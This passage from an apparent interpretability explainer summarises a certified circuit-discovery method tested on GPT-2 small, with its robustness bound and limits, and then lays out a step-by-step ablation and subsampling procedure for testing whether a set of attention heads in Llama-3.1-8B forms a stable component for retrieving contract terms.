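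Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a guarantee instead of a measurement. They repeat circuit discovery on many random subsamples of the prompts. If a component appears in more than a share $\tau$ of the runs, they certify it as part of the circuit. If it is absent from more than that share, they certify it as outside, and otherwise they make no decision. With high confidence, the certified decisions survive any $r$ additions, removals or replacements of prompts, where

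$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\ln(1.5-\tau)}{\ln p}\right\rfloor$$

and $p$ is the probability of leaving out each prompt in a run. With $\tau=0.95$ and $p=0.9$, $r$ is 5. If someone replaces five prompts, $0.9^5$ or 59% of the runs leave out all five, so the change can't affect them. Even if a component that appeared in 95% of the runs vanished from the other 41%, it would still appear in 54%, a majority.

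In tests on GPT-2 small, the certified circuits used up to 80% fewer edges than ordinary ones and were at least as accurate. But the guarantee covers only a few changes to the set of prompts, so if 200 prompts share one template, it doesn't cover switching them all to another template. The method could also miss redundant heads. If discovery picks each of two interchangeable heads half of the time, the method can't certify either one, even though the model needs at least one of them.

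### Testing a claim about a stable component

Researchers can combine these methods with the ablations and transfer tests from earlier work, for example to test whether 50 heads in Llama-3.1-8B form a stable component for retrieving terms from contracts.

1. The researcher first fixes the score, the number of heads and the type of ablation. Copying, QRHead and LOCOS scores pick out different heads, so the claim has to name one. For example, the researcher might take the top 50 heads by LOCOS score on 200 prompts from four templates, which state the terms in a paragraph, a table, a list and a letter.

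2. The next step is to report each head's activity for every prompt and every generated token, since an average could hide a head that works only on tables.

3. The researcher then ablates the 50 heads on a template that played no part in choosing them, such as an email thread, and does the same with several random sets of 50 from the same layers. The report should include the worst tenth of prompts and check that the model still writes coherently.

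4. For the transfer test, the researcher chooses another 50 heads on the email template and ablates each set on both kinds of prompt.

5. Finally, the researcher repeats the selection on many random subsamples of the original prompts. Suppose 35 heads make the list in at least 95% of the repeats, while the other 15 places go to a changing group of 40. If ablating the 35 alone cuts accuracy on the email template from 90% to 5%, they are good evidence of a stable component for contracts. If accuracy falls only to 60%, but ablating the changing group as well brings it down to 5%, the claim should cover all 75 heads and describe the 35 as a stable core.
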